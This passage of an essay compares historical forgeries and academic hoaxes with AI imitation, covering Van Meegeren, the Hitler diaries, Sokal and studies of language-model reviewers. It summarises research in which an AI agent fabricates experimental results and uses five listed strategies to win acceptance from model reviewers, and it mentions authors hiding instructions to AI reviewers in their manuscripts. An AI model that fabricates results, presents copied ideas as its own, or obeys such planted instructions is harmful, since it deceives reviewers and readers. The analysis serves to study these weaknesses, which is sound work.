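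This is possible because readers and classifiers use different evidence. A reader notices the opinions, the jokes and the smoke alarms, but doesn't notice that "upon" occurs once in 6,000 words or add up small differences in thirty other words. The most telling features in Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers included ordinary words such as "The" and "It", and contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several contractions appear twice in the list, probably because some of the texts had curly apostrophes and others had straight ones. A classifier can use this difference even though it has nothing to do with how a person writes or thinks. A model can therefore pick up the features that readers look for and still keep habits of its own that they don't notice.

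An imitation can also get past a classifier but fail to convince readers. Although the classifiers mistook Gemini's reviews for human writing more often than other models' reviews, someone who knew the reviewer's earlier texts would quickly spot the reused sentences. Success also depends on how hard the imitator tries. In earlier work that Gupta and Ishihara review, GPT-4o's imitations from simple prompts failed to get past established authorship-checking programs, while a more strategic attack with open-source models succeeded up to 78 percent of the time.

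## Forged Vermeers and the Hitler diaries: experts who judged by style

Mosteller and Wallace could count words in 98 papers of known authorship. Experts on paintings and historical documents often have much less to compare with, and they usually judge by looking. A connoisseur attributes pictures this way, from long familiarity with how a painter worked. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, the most respected connoisseur of Dutch painting, declared a recent forgery to be the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer. In 1983 the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper accepted about sixty volumes of recently forged diaries as Hitler's. Both men knew their subjects well, and the forgers benefited from what experts already believed.

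### What Bredius was looking for

Vermeer worked in Delft, died in 1675 and left about three dozen known paintings, most of them quiet domestic scenes. Collectors had almost forgotten him by the 1860s, when the French critic Théophile Thoré-Bürger attributed more than 70 works to him, about twice as many as scholars accept today. For decades afterwards, scholars hoped to find more.

Two early Vermeers puzzled scholars. *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary* had a religious subject, which was unusual for Vermeer, and *Diana and Her Companions* looked as if he might have studied in Italy. Keazor (2014) explains in *Das System Han van Meegerens* that scholars wondered whether other religious pictures had been lost and whether Vermeer had ever gone to Italy. Larry Silver, reviewing a biography of Van Meegeren for caa.reviews, writes that Bredius was searching for lost early works that showed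 the influence of Catholicism and of the Italian painter Caravaggio.

Han van Meegeren, a Dutch society portraitist, painted one for him. He had first tried a few interiors in Vermeer's usual manner but didn't sell them. As Essential Vermeer's *Van Meegeren* points out, anyone could have compared these with the real ones in museums, but there was almost nothing to compare a religious Vermeer with. Van Meegeren took the composition from Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus*, in which two disciples recognise the risen Christ as he blesses the bread. He added familiar Vermeer details, including a white jug, small dots of light on the bread and a signature. According to the London Review of Books, he had studied what leading critics wrote so that he could give them what they expected of an undiscovered Vermeer.

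He was just as careful with the materials. He took a seventeenth-century canvas and removed most of the old picture with pumice and water, but kept the network of cracks. Oil paint takes decades to harden, and soft paint reveals a forgery, so he mixed his pigments with Bakelite, an early plastic, and baked the canvas. He spent four years on experiments and then seven months on the picture.

A lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family's estate showed the result to Bredius. In April 1938, Press Association's *Dutch Old Master* reported that a family living modestly in Paris had kept the picture in a linen cupboard and owned it for 260 years, or since about three years after Vermeer's death. In the magazine Streven's version, it came from a rich Dutchman's neglected collection. Either story explained why no scholar had seen it.

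Bredius, by then in his eighties, announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine*. He wrote that he didn't need the signature or the dots on the bread to be convinced, and called the picture "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". He also said no other Vermeer had such sentiment or such understanding of the Bible story. He expected a lost religious Vermeer to be unlike the others, so he could count the differences as evidence for the painting rather than against it.

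Time's *From a Linen Closet* then took the echoes of Caravaggio and Leonardo as strong evidence that Vermeer had studied in Italy. The theory of an Italian journey had already helped the picture win acceptance, so the reasoning was circular. The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam bought the painting for 520,000 guilders.

### Resin, cracks and a confession

Van Meegeren was caught because of a sale, after years of doubts about his paintings had come to nothing. Another of his forged Vermeers, *Christ with the Adulteress*, had ended up with Hermann Göring, the German air force commander. In May 1945 the Dutch authorities traced it to van Meegeren and arrested him for collaboration, which could carry the death penalty. He said he had painted it himself, along with five other Vermeers and two pictures in the style of Pieter de Hooch.

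Many people didn't believe him, so the authorities had him paint another Vermeer, *Jesus among the Doctors*, under guard and with the same materials. According to Keazor, they accepted his confession only after this. The test proved that he could paint such pictures, but another good imitator might have done the same. *Fakes after Han van Meegeren*, a page on his work, reproduces stronger evidence, a sketch he made in custody to show where remains of the older painting would appear in an X-ray of *Emmaus*. He marked a small head, and the X-ray did show it.

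The court appointed an international committee led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans. In a genuine old painting, the cracks on the surface match those in the X-ray. RKD Studies' *Counting Vermeer* reports that the confiscated pictures had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-rays. The X-rays also showed little contrast between the lit and shaded parts of the faces, unlike the X-ray of *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Coremans identified the binding medium as Bakelite, a synthetic resin of a kind invented around 1900. The paint resisted the solvents that experts normally used to judge a picture's age, so van Meegeren's pictures had passed the usual test, and nobody had thought to look for Bakelite.

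The pigments were also evidence against him. The Art Newspaper reports that examiners found natural ultramarine, which Vermeer would have used, in Christ's robe in *Emmaus*, and modern cobalt blue in the picture that went to Göring. But later analysis found pigments from the nineteenth century in *Emmaus* as well, according to CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*.

In November 1947 the court sentenced van Meegeren to a year in prison, and he died the next month. Dirk Hannema, who had bought *Emmaus* as director of the Boijmans, still believed it was a Vermeer when he died in 1984.

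### Sixty volumes of Hitler

The West German magazine *Stern* announced in April 1983 that it had Hitler's private diaries. It had paid more than nine million marks for them through its reporter Gerd Heidemann, who got them from Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia who was forging them.

Kujau's story began with a real event. In April 1945 an aircraft carrying some of Hitler's belongings crashed near Dresden, and Hitler's pilot recalled in his memoirs how upset Hitler was at losing the papers on board. Historians therefore had reason to think that important documents had disappeared there. Kujau claimed that someone had rescued them and hidden them in East Germany, where it was difficult for a West German magazine to make enquiries in 1983.

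Trevor-Roper had investigated Hitler's death as a British intelligence officer and then written *The Last Days of Hitler*. He examined the diaries in a Zurich bank vault on behalf of *The Times*, whose owner wanted to buy the rights. The handwriting and signatures looked right to him, but the quantity of material impressed him more. Letters, drawings and other papers accompanied the diaries, and he asked why anyone would forge sixty volumes when six would do. He also relied on false assurances from *Stern* that tests had dated the paper to the right period and that the magazine knew the officer who had kept the diaries. On 23 April he wrote in *The Times* that he was "satisfied that the documents are authentic". He began to have doubts almost immediately, and he expressed them two days later at *Stern*'s press conference.

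There was a simple answer to his question about the sixty volumes, which is that *Stern* paid by the volume.

*Stern* had also commissioned handwriting comparisons. To keep its scoop secret, it sent the examiners only a few pages, along with samples of Hitler's handwriting for comparison. Some of those samples came from Heidemann's own collection, and Kujau had forged them too. The examiners reported that one person had written both sets of documents. This was true of the samples Kujau had forged, but the examiners assumed that the person was Hitler.

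Within two weeks of the announcement, scientists working for the West German Federal Archives established that the diaries were forged. The paper contained a whitening agent not used until the 1950s, and the bindings contained synthetic fibres. Ink tests indicated that the entries were very recent. Historians also found that Kujau had copied much of the content from a published edition of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, including some of its mistakes. He had put the wrong initials on some covers, "FH" instead of "AH", probably because the two capitals look alike in Gothic type.

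### A lost Shakespeare play and an invented poet

William Henry Ireland was a teenager in a London law office when he began forging Shakespeare documents in 1794, at first to please his father Samuel, a collector who adored Shakespeare. He wrote on blank leaves cut from old books, with ink that looked old, and said the documents came from a gentleman who wished to remain anonymous. They included a letter to Anne Hathaway and eventually a complete, supposedly lost play, *Vortigern*. James Boswell, Samuel Johnson's biographer, knelt and kissed the papers.

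The playwright Richard Brinsley Sheridan found *Vortigern* crude, but he set aside his doubts because the papers looked old, and bought it for the Drury Lane theatre. By Ireland's account, he decided that Shakespeare must have been very young when he wrote it, and asked who could look at the papers "and not believe them to be ancient".

Edmond Malone, the leading Shakespeare scholar, published a refutation of more than 400 pages two days before the first night of *Vortigern*. He worked from the documents Samuel Ireland had printed, and examined their spelling, vocabulary, handwriting and dates. One letter, supposedly from Queen Elizabeth to Shakespeare at the Globe theatre, invited him to perform before her and the Earl of Leicester. Leicester had died in 1588, about a decade before the Globe was built. The audience laughed at the play on 2 April 1796, and it had no second performance. William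 Henry confessed to the forgeries that year, but his father refused to believe that he had the talent to make them.

The Ern Malley hoax imitated no real author. In 1943 James McAuley and Harold Stewart, two Australian poets who disliked modernist verse, invented a dead mechanic named Ern Malley and wrote his collected poems, by their own account in a single afternoon. They took phrases from whatever was on the desk, including a dictionary of quotations and an American report on draining mosquito breeding grounds. They sent the poems to Max Harris, the young editor of the modernist magazine *Angry Penguins*, with a letter from Malley's fictitious sister. Harris devoted a special issue to the poems in 1944, and a Sydney newspaper exposed the hoax within weeks.

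Harris and other defenders, including the English critic Herbert Read, still argued that the poems were good whatever their origin. Perhaps McAuley and Stewart wrote more freely when they thought they were writing nonsense. The argument is serious, and later anthologies of Australian poetry have included Malley. It works because readers can value poems regardless of who wrote them, whereas the diaries have very little value to a historian if Hitler didn't write them. A colleague could defend a simulated Vogt's suggestion as Harris defended the poems, but couldn't use Vogt's name to support it. The next section describes later, similar hoaxes on academic journals.

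### How accepted forgeries change the standard

To deceive an expert, a forger has to match the expert's idea of the style, which may differ from the style itself. Jonathan Lopez, who wrote the biography that Silver reviewed, told Essential Vermeer (2009) that a fake succeeds by its "power to sway the contemporary mind" more than by fidelity to the past. He thinks the biblical Vermeers resembled Nazi art, which made them attractive then and makes them look bizarre now. Silver finds this explanation too neat, and considers Bredius's search for a Catholic, Caravaggesque Vermeer at least as important. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) gives a less political example of the same effect. The deep-set, hollow eyes in *Emmaus* look more like photographs of 1930s celebrities than like Vermeer's portraits, and critics of the 1930s rated the picture even higher because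 they liked such features.

Once experts have accepted a forgery, they use it to judge the next one. After *Emmaus*, van Meegeren worked faster and more carelessly, and his pictures looked more and more like his own modern work. He reused the white jug. But buyers compared the new pictures with *Emmaus* and its successors, and they matched because the same man had painted them all.

By 1943 van Meegeren had sold six forged Vermeers with biblical subjects. Scholars then knew of only one biblical Vermeer that is now accepted as genuine, *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*. An expert learning what a biblical Vermeer looked like therefore had seven pictures to study, six of them by van Meegeren.

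When *Emmaus* appeared, the accepted Vermeers it could be compared with already included false ones. In 1932 Bredius had praised another false Vermeer, a lady and gentleman at a spinet, as one of the master's "finest gems" (The Art Newspaper, 2006). In 1935 Hannema organised an exhibition of fifteen supposed Vermeers. Six were not authentic according to Essential Vermeer, and The New York Review of Books puts the share of genuine ones at about half. The published record of Hitler's writing also contained forgeries. In 1980 two German historians published a large collection of his early writings, and dozens of the documents in it were later found to be forged by Kujau.

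In the odds formula from the previous section, strong hopes and a good story about an object's origin raise the initial odds. Lopez thinks that nobody could pass off a new Vermeer today, because experts no longer expect one to turn up. Forged reference samples instead distort the likelihood ratio, because the expert uses van Meegeren's paintings to estimate how probable a picture's features would be if Vermeer had painted it.

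Hopes and provenance also affect how closely people examine a painting. During the German occupation, Dutch buyers wanted to keep national treasures from being exported or destroyed, and Keazor thinks the pressure to decide quickly helped sell the weakest fakes. Museums also competed with each other. Hannema had beaten the Rijksmuseum to *Emmaus*, and in 1943 the Dutch state paid about 1.3 million guilders to get *The Washing of the Feet* for the Rijksmuseum.

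The same thing could happen with the simulated Vogt. If colleagues file its drafts alongside her posts and later judge a newer simulation against the whole folder, they will partly be measuring how well one imitation matches another, and nobody will be able to tell from the verdict alone.

### Goodman on differences that people learn to see

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used van Meegeren's forgeries in *Languages of Art* (1968) to argue that a perfect fake and its original still differ aesthetically for someone who cannot tell them apart. He imagines a person looking at a painting and an excellent forgery of it. Laboratory tests have shown which is the forgery, but the person sees no difference by "merely looking", without instruments. Goodman asks whether anything the person can't see now could make an aesthetic difference between the pictures for that person now.

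*Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) sets out Goodman's three reasons for saying that two pictures can differ aesthetically even for a person who can't yet tell them apart by looking. Knowing that one picture is a forgery is evidence that there may be a difference the person can learn to see. It also makes looking at the pictures now a way of training to see that difference. And it changes what the person should attend to, so the experience of looking at the two pictures is already different. The argument depends on the fact that people get better at looking with practice, as wine tasters get better at tasting.

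Goodman explains why an ordinary museum visitor can now easily tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer when the best experts of the 1930s could not. Those experts had to decide whether a single unfamiliar picture belonged with the known Vermeers, which he calls the "precedent-class". Each fake they accepted changed that class and made the next fake easier to accept. Once the forgeries were exposed, the fakes were moved out of the Vermeer class into a class of their own, and viewers could learn what the pictures in each class had in common.

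Critics have objected to Goodman calling the difference "aesthetic". If the difference is only that Vermeer painted one picture and van Meegeren the other, it seems historical rather than aesthetic, and Allesøe argues that Goodman never explains why it bears on the picture's value as art. An earlier philosopher, Alfred Lessing, held that being forged makes no difference to a work's aesthetic value, and that a forgery's fault is a lack of originality. The objection seems fair to me about beauty, but it doesn't affect the point about learning.

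On Goodman's account, a connoisseur's failure to spot a fake shows only that one person couldn't tell it from an original at one time. This counters a common argument against experts. The Brooklyn Rail's *Art Placebo* (2013) reports the critic Blake Gopnik's view that whenever a fake fools a connoisseur, people have no reason to think it worse than an original. By Goodman's reasoning, if Vogt's colleagues can't tell her answers from the simulation's this week, they may still be able to after seeing fifty labelled pairs. But Goodman only claims that there *may* be a difference to learn, and looking harder won't help if there is none.

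Learning also takes deliberate effort. Irvin argues that people should go on studying known forgeries beside the originals, because taking the forgeries off the museum wall does not correct the mistaken ideas about the painter that people formed while they hung there. The scholar A. B. de Vries had to revise his whole book on Vermeer. The 1939 edition listed 43 works and the 1948 edition listed 35, because he now felt that he had to remove every doubtful one.

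### How often connoisseurs are right

Some experts did reject forgeries by eye. The art dealers Duveen judged *Emmaus* a fake when it was for sale. Willy Auping, a curator at the Kröller-Müller Museum, wrote in his diary that *The Washing of the Feet* was "just bad and crude", and that it was absurd to think Vermeer could have painted it. In 1908 four connoisseurs, among them Bernard Berenson and Cornelis Hofstede de Groot, visited the mansion of the American collector Peter Widener and exposed the fakes that the Dutch dealer Leo Nardus had sold. In the Hitler case, the American manuscript dealer Kenneth Rendell used much the same method as *Stern*'s examiners, but he compared the diaries with reliable samples of Hitler's writing and found that several capital letters were wrong.

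Nobody knows how often connoisseurs succeed, because undetected fakes aren't counted as failures and dealers who decline to buy a fake leave little record of it. People also make their records look better afterwards. The art historian Maurits van Dantzig said in 1947 that he had known since 1939 that *Emmaus* was forged, and that the war had delayed his book about it. Duveen's firm was proud of having rejected *Emmaus*, but Lopez points out that van Meegeren's circle had probably fooled the same firm with two Vermeers a decade earlier.

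The lists of Vermeers give a rough idea of how often experts accepted works he did not paint. Later scholars rejected about half of Thoré-Bürger's list, six or seven of the fifteen pictures in Hannema's exhibition, and eight of the 43 works (19 percent) in de Vries's first edition. These figures come from a period when people were eager to find more Vermeers, and they depend on today's list being correct, though scholars drew it up partly by eye. They don't measure how often experts reject a genuine work.

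In most of these cases, the decisive evidence was something the forger had not imitated, such as the depth of the cracks, the whitener in the paper or the year of Leicester's death. Tests on Kujau's paper exposed him within days, but Ireland's paper really was old, so testing it would only have strengthened his case. Malone caught Ireland by reading the text. Someone testing an imitation therefore needs some idea of how the imitator made it. A later section applies this to simulated researchers.

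## Papers that sounded right to expert reviewers

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal hoaxed an academic journal much as McAuley and Stewart had hoaxed *Angry Penguins*. He wrote an article of deliberate nonsense in the style of cultural studies, a field that examines science, literature and the media as products of society, and the journal *Social Text* published it. Connoisseurs judging a lost Vermeer have little to go on except other Vermeers, but a research article is supposed to contain its own argument and evidence, so its reviewers have more to check, though how much depends on the article.

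### Sokal's article in *Social Text*

Sokal taught at New York University and thought that parts of the academic humanities had lost respect for evidence. He explains in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he wanted to know whether a leading journal would publish an article full of nonsense if "it sounded good" and flattered the editors' ideology. He submitted such an article late in 1994, according to *Sokal's Hoax* (1996). In it, he claimed that quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to reconcile quantum physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, supports progressive politics.

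Sokal opened the article by mocking the "dogma" that there is an external world whose properties don't depend on human beings. He then declared, without argument, that physical reality is "a social and linguistic construct". He presented the "morphogenetic field", a New Age idea, as a cutting-edge theory of quantum gravity. He claimed that quantum field theory had confirmed the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's speculations, and he linked feminist politics to the mathematical axiom of equality, which is only the rule that two sets are identical if they have the same elements. He used puns, strained analogies and citations of authorities in place of arguments, and according to *Swallow Hard* those authorities included the people who would judge the article. The works he cited were real and the quotations accurate. He meant any physics or mathematics undergraduate to see that the article was a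 spoof.

A collective of editors at *Social Text* read submissions and voted on them, without outside referees. Bruce Robbins, a co-editor at the time, writes thirty years later in *Belittled Magazine* that Sokal's essay got only four readings, but all four were positive and that was enough. The other co-editor, Andrew Ross, posted his version of events to a mailing list in May 1996, soon after Sokal revealed the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca*. Windward (1996), in *Re: Sokal article*, forwarded Ross's post to another list.

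By Ross's account, the editors found the article "a little hokey" and out of date, and would have rejected it if a humanities scholar had sent it. They took it for a scientist's earnest attempt to find support for his field in postmodern philosophy, and thought it might interest readers as an example of one. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. He resisted, so they put the article aside. Some months later they assembled a special issue on the "Science Wars", a dispute over what critics in the humanities could say about science, and decided his article would fit.

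If Ross is right, the editors disliked the article's style but gave it credit because its author was a physicist, so they did not accept it because it sounded right. Discover's *I Refute It Thus* likewise reports that they thought it reasonable to assume an established physicist would have his physics straight. But Ross wrote his account after the hoax had embarrassed him. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal writes that part of the chronology conflicts with his saved letters and emails, and that the editors' explanations, if true, might be worse than the incident. Robbins now calls the acceptance "a dumb mistake".

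Steve Fuller, a sociologist who had an article in the same issue, is a clearer case of an expert fooled by the style. In Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the hoax, Fuller admits that he did not detect it at first. He noticed that Sokal's "vast erudition in cultural studies" seemed misplaced, but he concluded that Sokal had resorted to postmodern jargon because he knew too little about the history of physics.

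The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that scholars have to trust one another's sincerity, so a hoax that abuses this trust proves little. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied in *Lingua Franca* that the force of this objection depends on the kind of paper. Referees usually can't verify a report of an experiment, so they have to believe what the authors say they did and found. Sokal instead offered an argument, which anyone could judge by reading it, and the editors could have asked a physicist about the physics. They were unable to check only whether Sokal believed what he wrote, and Boghossian and Nagel think they didn't need to know that.

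### What one acceptance shows

Sokal at first claimed that his experiment showed, at the very least, that some fashionable parts of the American academic left were "getting intellectually lazy". A year later, in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, Sokal (1997) wrote that the publication of his parody proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had failed in their duty, not that cultural studies is nonsense or even that its standards are generally lax.

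The later claim is right. Sokal had called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled", and a single acceptance without a control shows very little about a field. Even if the editors of *Social Text* would have accepted only one such article in twenty, a hoaxer would have succeeded on the first attempt 5 percent of the time, so one success can't rule out a rate that low. The public also hears mostly about hoaxes that work, because a hoaxer whose article is rejected has nothing to reveal.

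A high acceptance rate would not show why the papers were accepted, either. Sokal's article had the right vocabulary, a conclusion that the editors liked and a physicist's name at the top. To find out which of these mattered, he would have had to submit several versions, perhaps one in plain English, one with the opposite politics and one by an unknown author. To show that cultural studies was worse than other fields, he would have had to submit similar articles to journals in those fields too.

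More submissions help, but they don't replace a comparison group. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent a paper to 304 open-access publishers, and 157 accepted it despite errors that any competent reviewer should have caught. This is good evidence that many of those publishers reviewed badly. But he sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results could not show whether open-access journals were any worse.

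### What reviewers could have checked

In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that generates computer science papers. It fills sentence and section templates with randomly chosen technical phrases, then adds made-up graphs and references. The papers are grammatical but meaningless. A conference accepted one, "Rooter", without review. Years later the computer scientist Cyril Labbé found more than 120 SCIgen papers in conference proceedings from the publishers Springer and IEEE. A reviewer could have caught these by reading a single paragraph attentively, so their publication is much stronger evidence that no expert read them than that technical vocabulary deceives experts.

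Around 2001, Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French television presenters with doctorates, published several articles in physics journals about the state of the universe at the Big Bang. The articles were full of terms from advanced mathematics. In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that they were a hoax like Sokal's, but aimed at physics. *D'une affaire aux autres* mentions this as an attempt to launch a "Reverse Sokal Affair". The brothers insisted that they meant every word. Physicists who then read the papers closely found that many of the sentences didn't connect into an argument, and the editors of one of the journals, *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, said that the paper it published had not met their standards.

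Because the Bogdanovs' work was theoretical, the referees could in principle have checked all of it. But it used several specialised branches of mathematics, and few people know them all. A referee who couldn't follow a step may have blamed himself. Sokal says he once wondered whether his own failure to understand French theory was his fault. Nobody can settle whether the Bogdanovs were hoaxers, since they never confessed, but the referees should have done the same thing either way.

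In 2017 and 2018 James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 bogus papers for journals in gender studies and related fields. When a reporter exposed the project, journals had accepted seven, four of which were already in print, and rejected six. The other seven were still under review. Seven acceptances out of thirteen decisions is far more informative than Sokal's one out of one, and the hoaxers reported their rejections. But they had no control, because they didn't send equally bad papers to journals in other fields. They also learned from referees' comments as they went, so the acceptance rate partly reflects how good they had become at writing such papers.

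Some of the papers contained invented data. In the best known, a fictitious researcher claimed to have watched dogs mating in the parks of Portland, Oregon, and examined the genitals of nearly ten thousand dogs. Referees couldn't check the observations, but they could have asked how one person made so many. Another paper, accepted but not published, reworked part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as a feminist essay. Its referees could hardly have been expected to recognise the source, but they had the whole argument and could have judged whether the reasoning was sound. The two papers therefore support different complaints, and critics who cite the number seven usually don't say which papers they mean.

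### Papers written without experiments

Language models can now write machine learning papers of this kind in large numbers. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, built an agent that writes research papers without doing any research, and tested whether model reviewers would accept them. GPT-5 proposed the topics and wrote the papers. The agent made up experimental results, drew figures and tables from them, and then wrote a complete paper around the figures, with citations. The researchers kept only papers that compiled and had all the expected parts.

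They told the agent to use one of five strategies, or all five together:

- claim extraordinary improvements over the best existing method;
- compare only with methods that make the new one look good, and leave the uncertainty out of the main table;
- add statistical decoration, such as precise p-values, tidy tables and links to code that is "forthcoming";
- polish the presentation, with flawless cross-references, consistent terminology and professional typography;
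- include a theorem whose proof looks rigorous but hides a subtle mistake.

Polishing the presentation is legitimate in a real paper, but Jiang and colleagues count it as manipulation here because it makes invented claims more persuasive.

Three models from 2025, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then gave each paper an overall score, and the researchers averaged the three scores. To set acceptance thresholds, they had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference that accepted about 32 percent of its submissions. They set the stricter threshold at 7, so that the models accepted about the same share of the real papers as the conference did. They set the looser one at 6.667, the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers. If the scores are whole numbers, the thresholds correspond to totals of 21 and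 20 points, so a paper that passes only the looser one is one point short of the stricter one.

| Strategy | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Statistical decoration | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
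| Flawed proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The 82 percent in Jiang and colleagues' abstract comes from the looser threshold. The stricter one gives a fairer comparison with real papers. By that measure, invented papers using the least successful strategy did about as well as real submissions, and those claiming extraordinary gains did about twice as well. Sokal had no such control. But none of the six groups consisted of invented papers written without any strategy, so we can't tell from the table how much each strategy added.

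The most successful strategy also relied on more than style, because it claimed a method that beat all its rivals by a wide margin. Such a paper would deserve acceptance if the results were real. The reviewers had only the paper and couldn't run experiments, so in Boghossian and Nagel's terms, they had to take the results on trust. Papers with a flawed proof had the mistake on the page, yet they still passed the stricter threshold 35.4 percent of the time.

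The reviewers also gave accepting scores to papers whose integrity they had questioned. This is harder to excuse, because a human reviewer who suspected fraud would normally not recommend acceptance. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify reviews that raised integrity concerns, such as possible fabrication of results. When o3 raised such a concern, it still gave the paper an accepting score in 26 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the strategy. Under three of the six setups, o4-mini did so every time, but it raised concerns about only 2 to 8 percent of papers, so those figures are based on a handful of reviews. The o3 figures are more reliable because it raised concerns about 26 to 51 percent of papers.

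The researchers then tried to make the reviewers more careful. They mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ICLR submissions and asked each model to say in its review whether the paper was likely to be fabricated, with quotations as evidence. The share of papers on which at least one reviewer raised a concern rose from 57 to 86 percent. But the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 percent, so the reviewers clearly hadn't become stricter. The acceptance figures cover real and fabricated papers together, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved.

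The models did little better than guessing at detecting fabricated papers. When asked to review papers and check for fabrication at once, o3 flagged 82 percent of the fabricated papers but also 45 percent of the real ones, and was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When asked only to look for fabrication, it flagged 98 percent of the fabricated papers and 84 percent of the real ones, and its accuracy fell to 57 percent. GPT-4.1 flagged nothing when asked to review and check at once, so whether a paper was flagged in these tests depended largely on which model read it.

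Jiang and colleagues tested no human reviewers, and the three models are now well behind the best available. The researchers deliberately left out reviewers who could search the literature or run code. They recommend that a paper flagged by a reviewer not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

### Changing the presentation and keeping the evidence

One way to measure how much presentation matters is to rewrite a paper without changing its evidence and see whether its scores change. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, lists several controlled studies of model reviewers that did something close to this. The reviewers' judgments shifted although the underlying science had not improved. Authors can also exploit this effect by repeatedly submitting a draft to a model reviewer and revising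 it towards a higher score. Some have tried a cruder method, hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in manuscripts they posted publicly.

The survey also describes the limits of such experiments. If a paper's score rises when only its wording changes, the reviewer is sensitive to wording. That may be harmless, because a clearer paper is easier to assess and a reviewer may reasonably prefer it. The experiments also don't show whether a conference would have made a different decision. Wang and colleagues find good evidence that people can manipulate model reviewers and that some have tried, but less evidence about how authors adapt once conferences ban it.

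The reverse experiment keeps the presentation and changes the evidence. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have mostly evaluated AI reviewers by how closely their scores and comments resemble those of human reviewers. A system can do well on that measure by learning what reviews sound like. They instead inserted errors into 257 published papers from five AI conferences and tested whether AI reviewers found them.

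The researchers first had a model rewrite randomly chosen passages to contradict the rest of the paper, but some of these errors undermined the main claim and others concerned trivial details. So they used a model to map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and placed errors at different distances from the main claim. This produced 1,164 papers with one contradiction each. Review systems found errors close to the main claim more often than distant ones, as good reviewers should. Some of the inserted errors were probably easier to notice than natural ones. In a check of 50, human raters thought 34 percent did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them, although only 8 percent sounded obviously machine-written.

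A reviewer who judges the science should react strongly to a contradiction and hardly at all to a change in wording. Vogt's colleagues could test themselves in the same way by reversing the conclusion about detectors in one of her posts, keeping the odds and the smoke alarms, and seeing whether anyone objects.

### Asking experts to look for copying

Reviewers also find different things depending on what they are asked to look for. Several studies have concluded from expert ratings that language models can produce novel research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers in natural language processing rated ideas without knowing where they came from. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.84 for ideas written by 49 human researchers. The raters considered the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

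In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to read 50 AI-written research documents and search for existing work that resembled them. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, reproducing its method step by step, or borrowed substantially from one. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the earlier papers. Most of the remaining documents also resembled earlier work to some degree. The AI systems hadn't credited their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors did badly at finding those sources.

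The two results are compatible. The raters in the earlier study judged how new an idea seemed, which depends on what they had read. A paraphrase of a little-known paper will seem new to anyone who hasn't seen that paper, especially if the model has changed the vocabulary. Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched for the original paper, which a model judge that reads only the final text can't do.

The 24 percent also needs to be compared with the rate for proposals by human researchers, who reuse ideas too, sometimes without knowing it. Thirteen experts who spent hours on their colleagues' proposals would surely find some overlap. People asked to find similarities may also see too many of them, although the confirmation by the original authors makes this less of a worry. Still, the finding is a good reason not to trust a novelty rating unless the raters searched for earlier work.

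### Why fluency used to be evidence

Experts have good reasons to consider how a text sounds. Until recently, learning to write like a specialist took years of reading the field's papers, attending its seminars and having drafts harshly criticized by people who knew better. Anyone who had done this had usually also learned which problems were hard, which methods failed and what counted as evidence. A reviewer with fifty papers to read could therefore treat fluency as a quick sign of competence and usually be right.

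The odds formula from the Federalist case shows how strongly fluency indicates that a paper is sound. Suppose 80 percent of sound submissions are fluent and only 10 percent of unsound ones are. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so a reviewer who started with even odds should favour soundness by 8 to 1 after reading a fluent paper. If everyone has a language model and the shares rise to 95 and 90 percent, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and the same paper should barely change her odds. These figures are invented, but the ratio falls whenever fluent writing becomes easy for people who lack competence.

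*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) reports that more complex prose went with a better chance of acceptance among papers probably written without AI, but a worse chance among papers probably written with AI help. The researchers inferred AI use from the text, so they will have misclassified some papers.

Imitating a field well used to take a lot of work. Sokal had to read much of the literature he was mocking and document it in dozens of footnotes, and the hoaxers of 2017–2018 spent about a year on their papers. SCIgen took little effort to use, but its papers didn't fool anyone who read them. The agent that Jiang and colleagues built produced papers at almost no cost per paper, and they got past reviewers that were at least looking at the text. General readers can be fooled in the same way. A later section describes small models whose confident,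 ChatGPT-like answers misled human raters about their accuracy. The problem may also affect model judges that rate how well an AI system resembles a named expert.

Judging scientists by their fluency was always unfair too, because a careful scientist writing in a second language could easily sound less competent than a careless native speaker. Jiang and colleagues warn that automated fraud detectors trained mostly on mainstream academic prose may repeat this mistake by treating unusual writing as suspicious.

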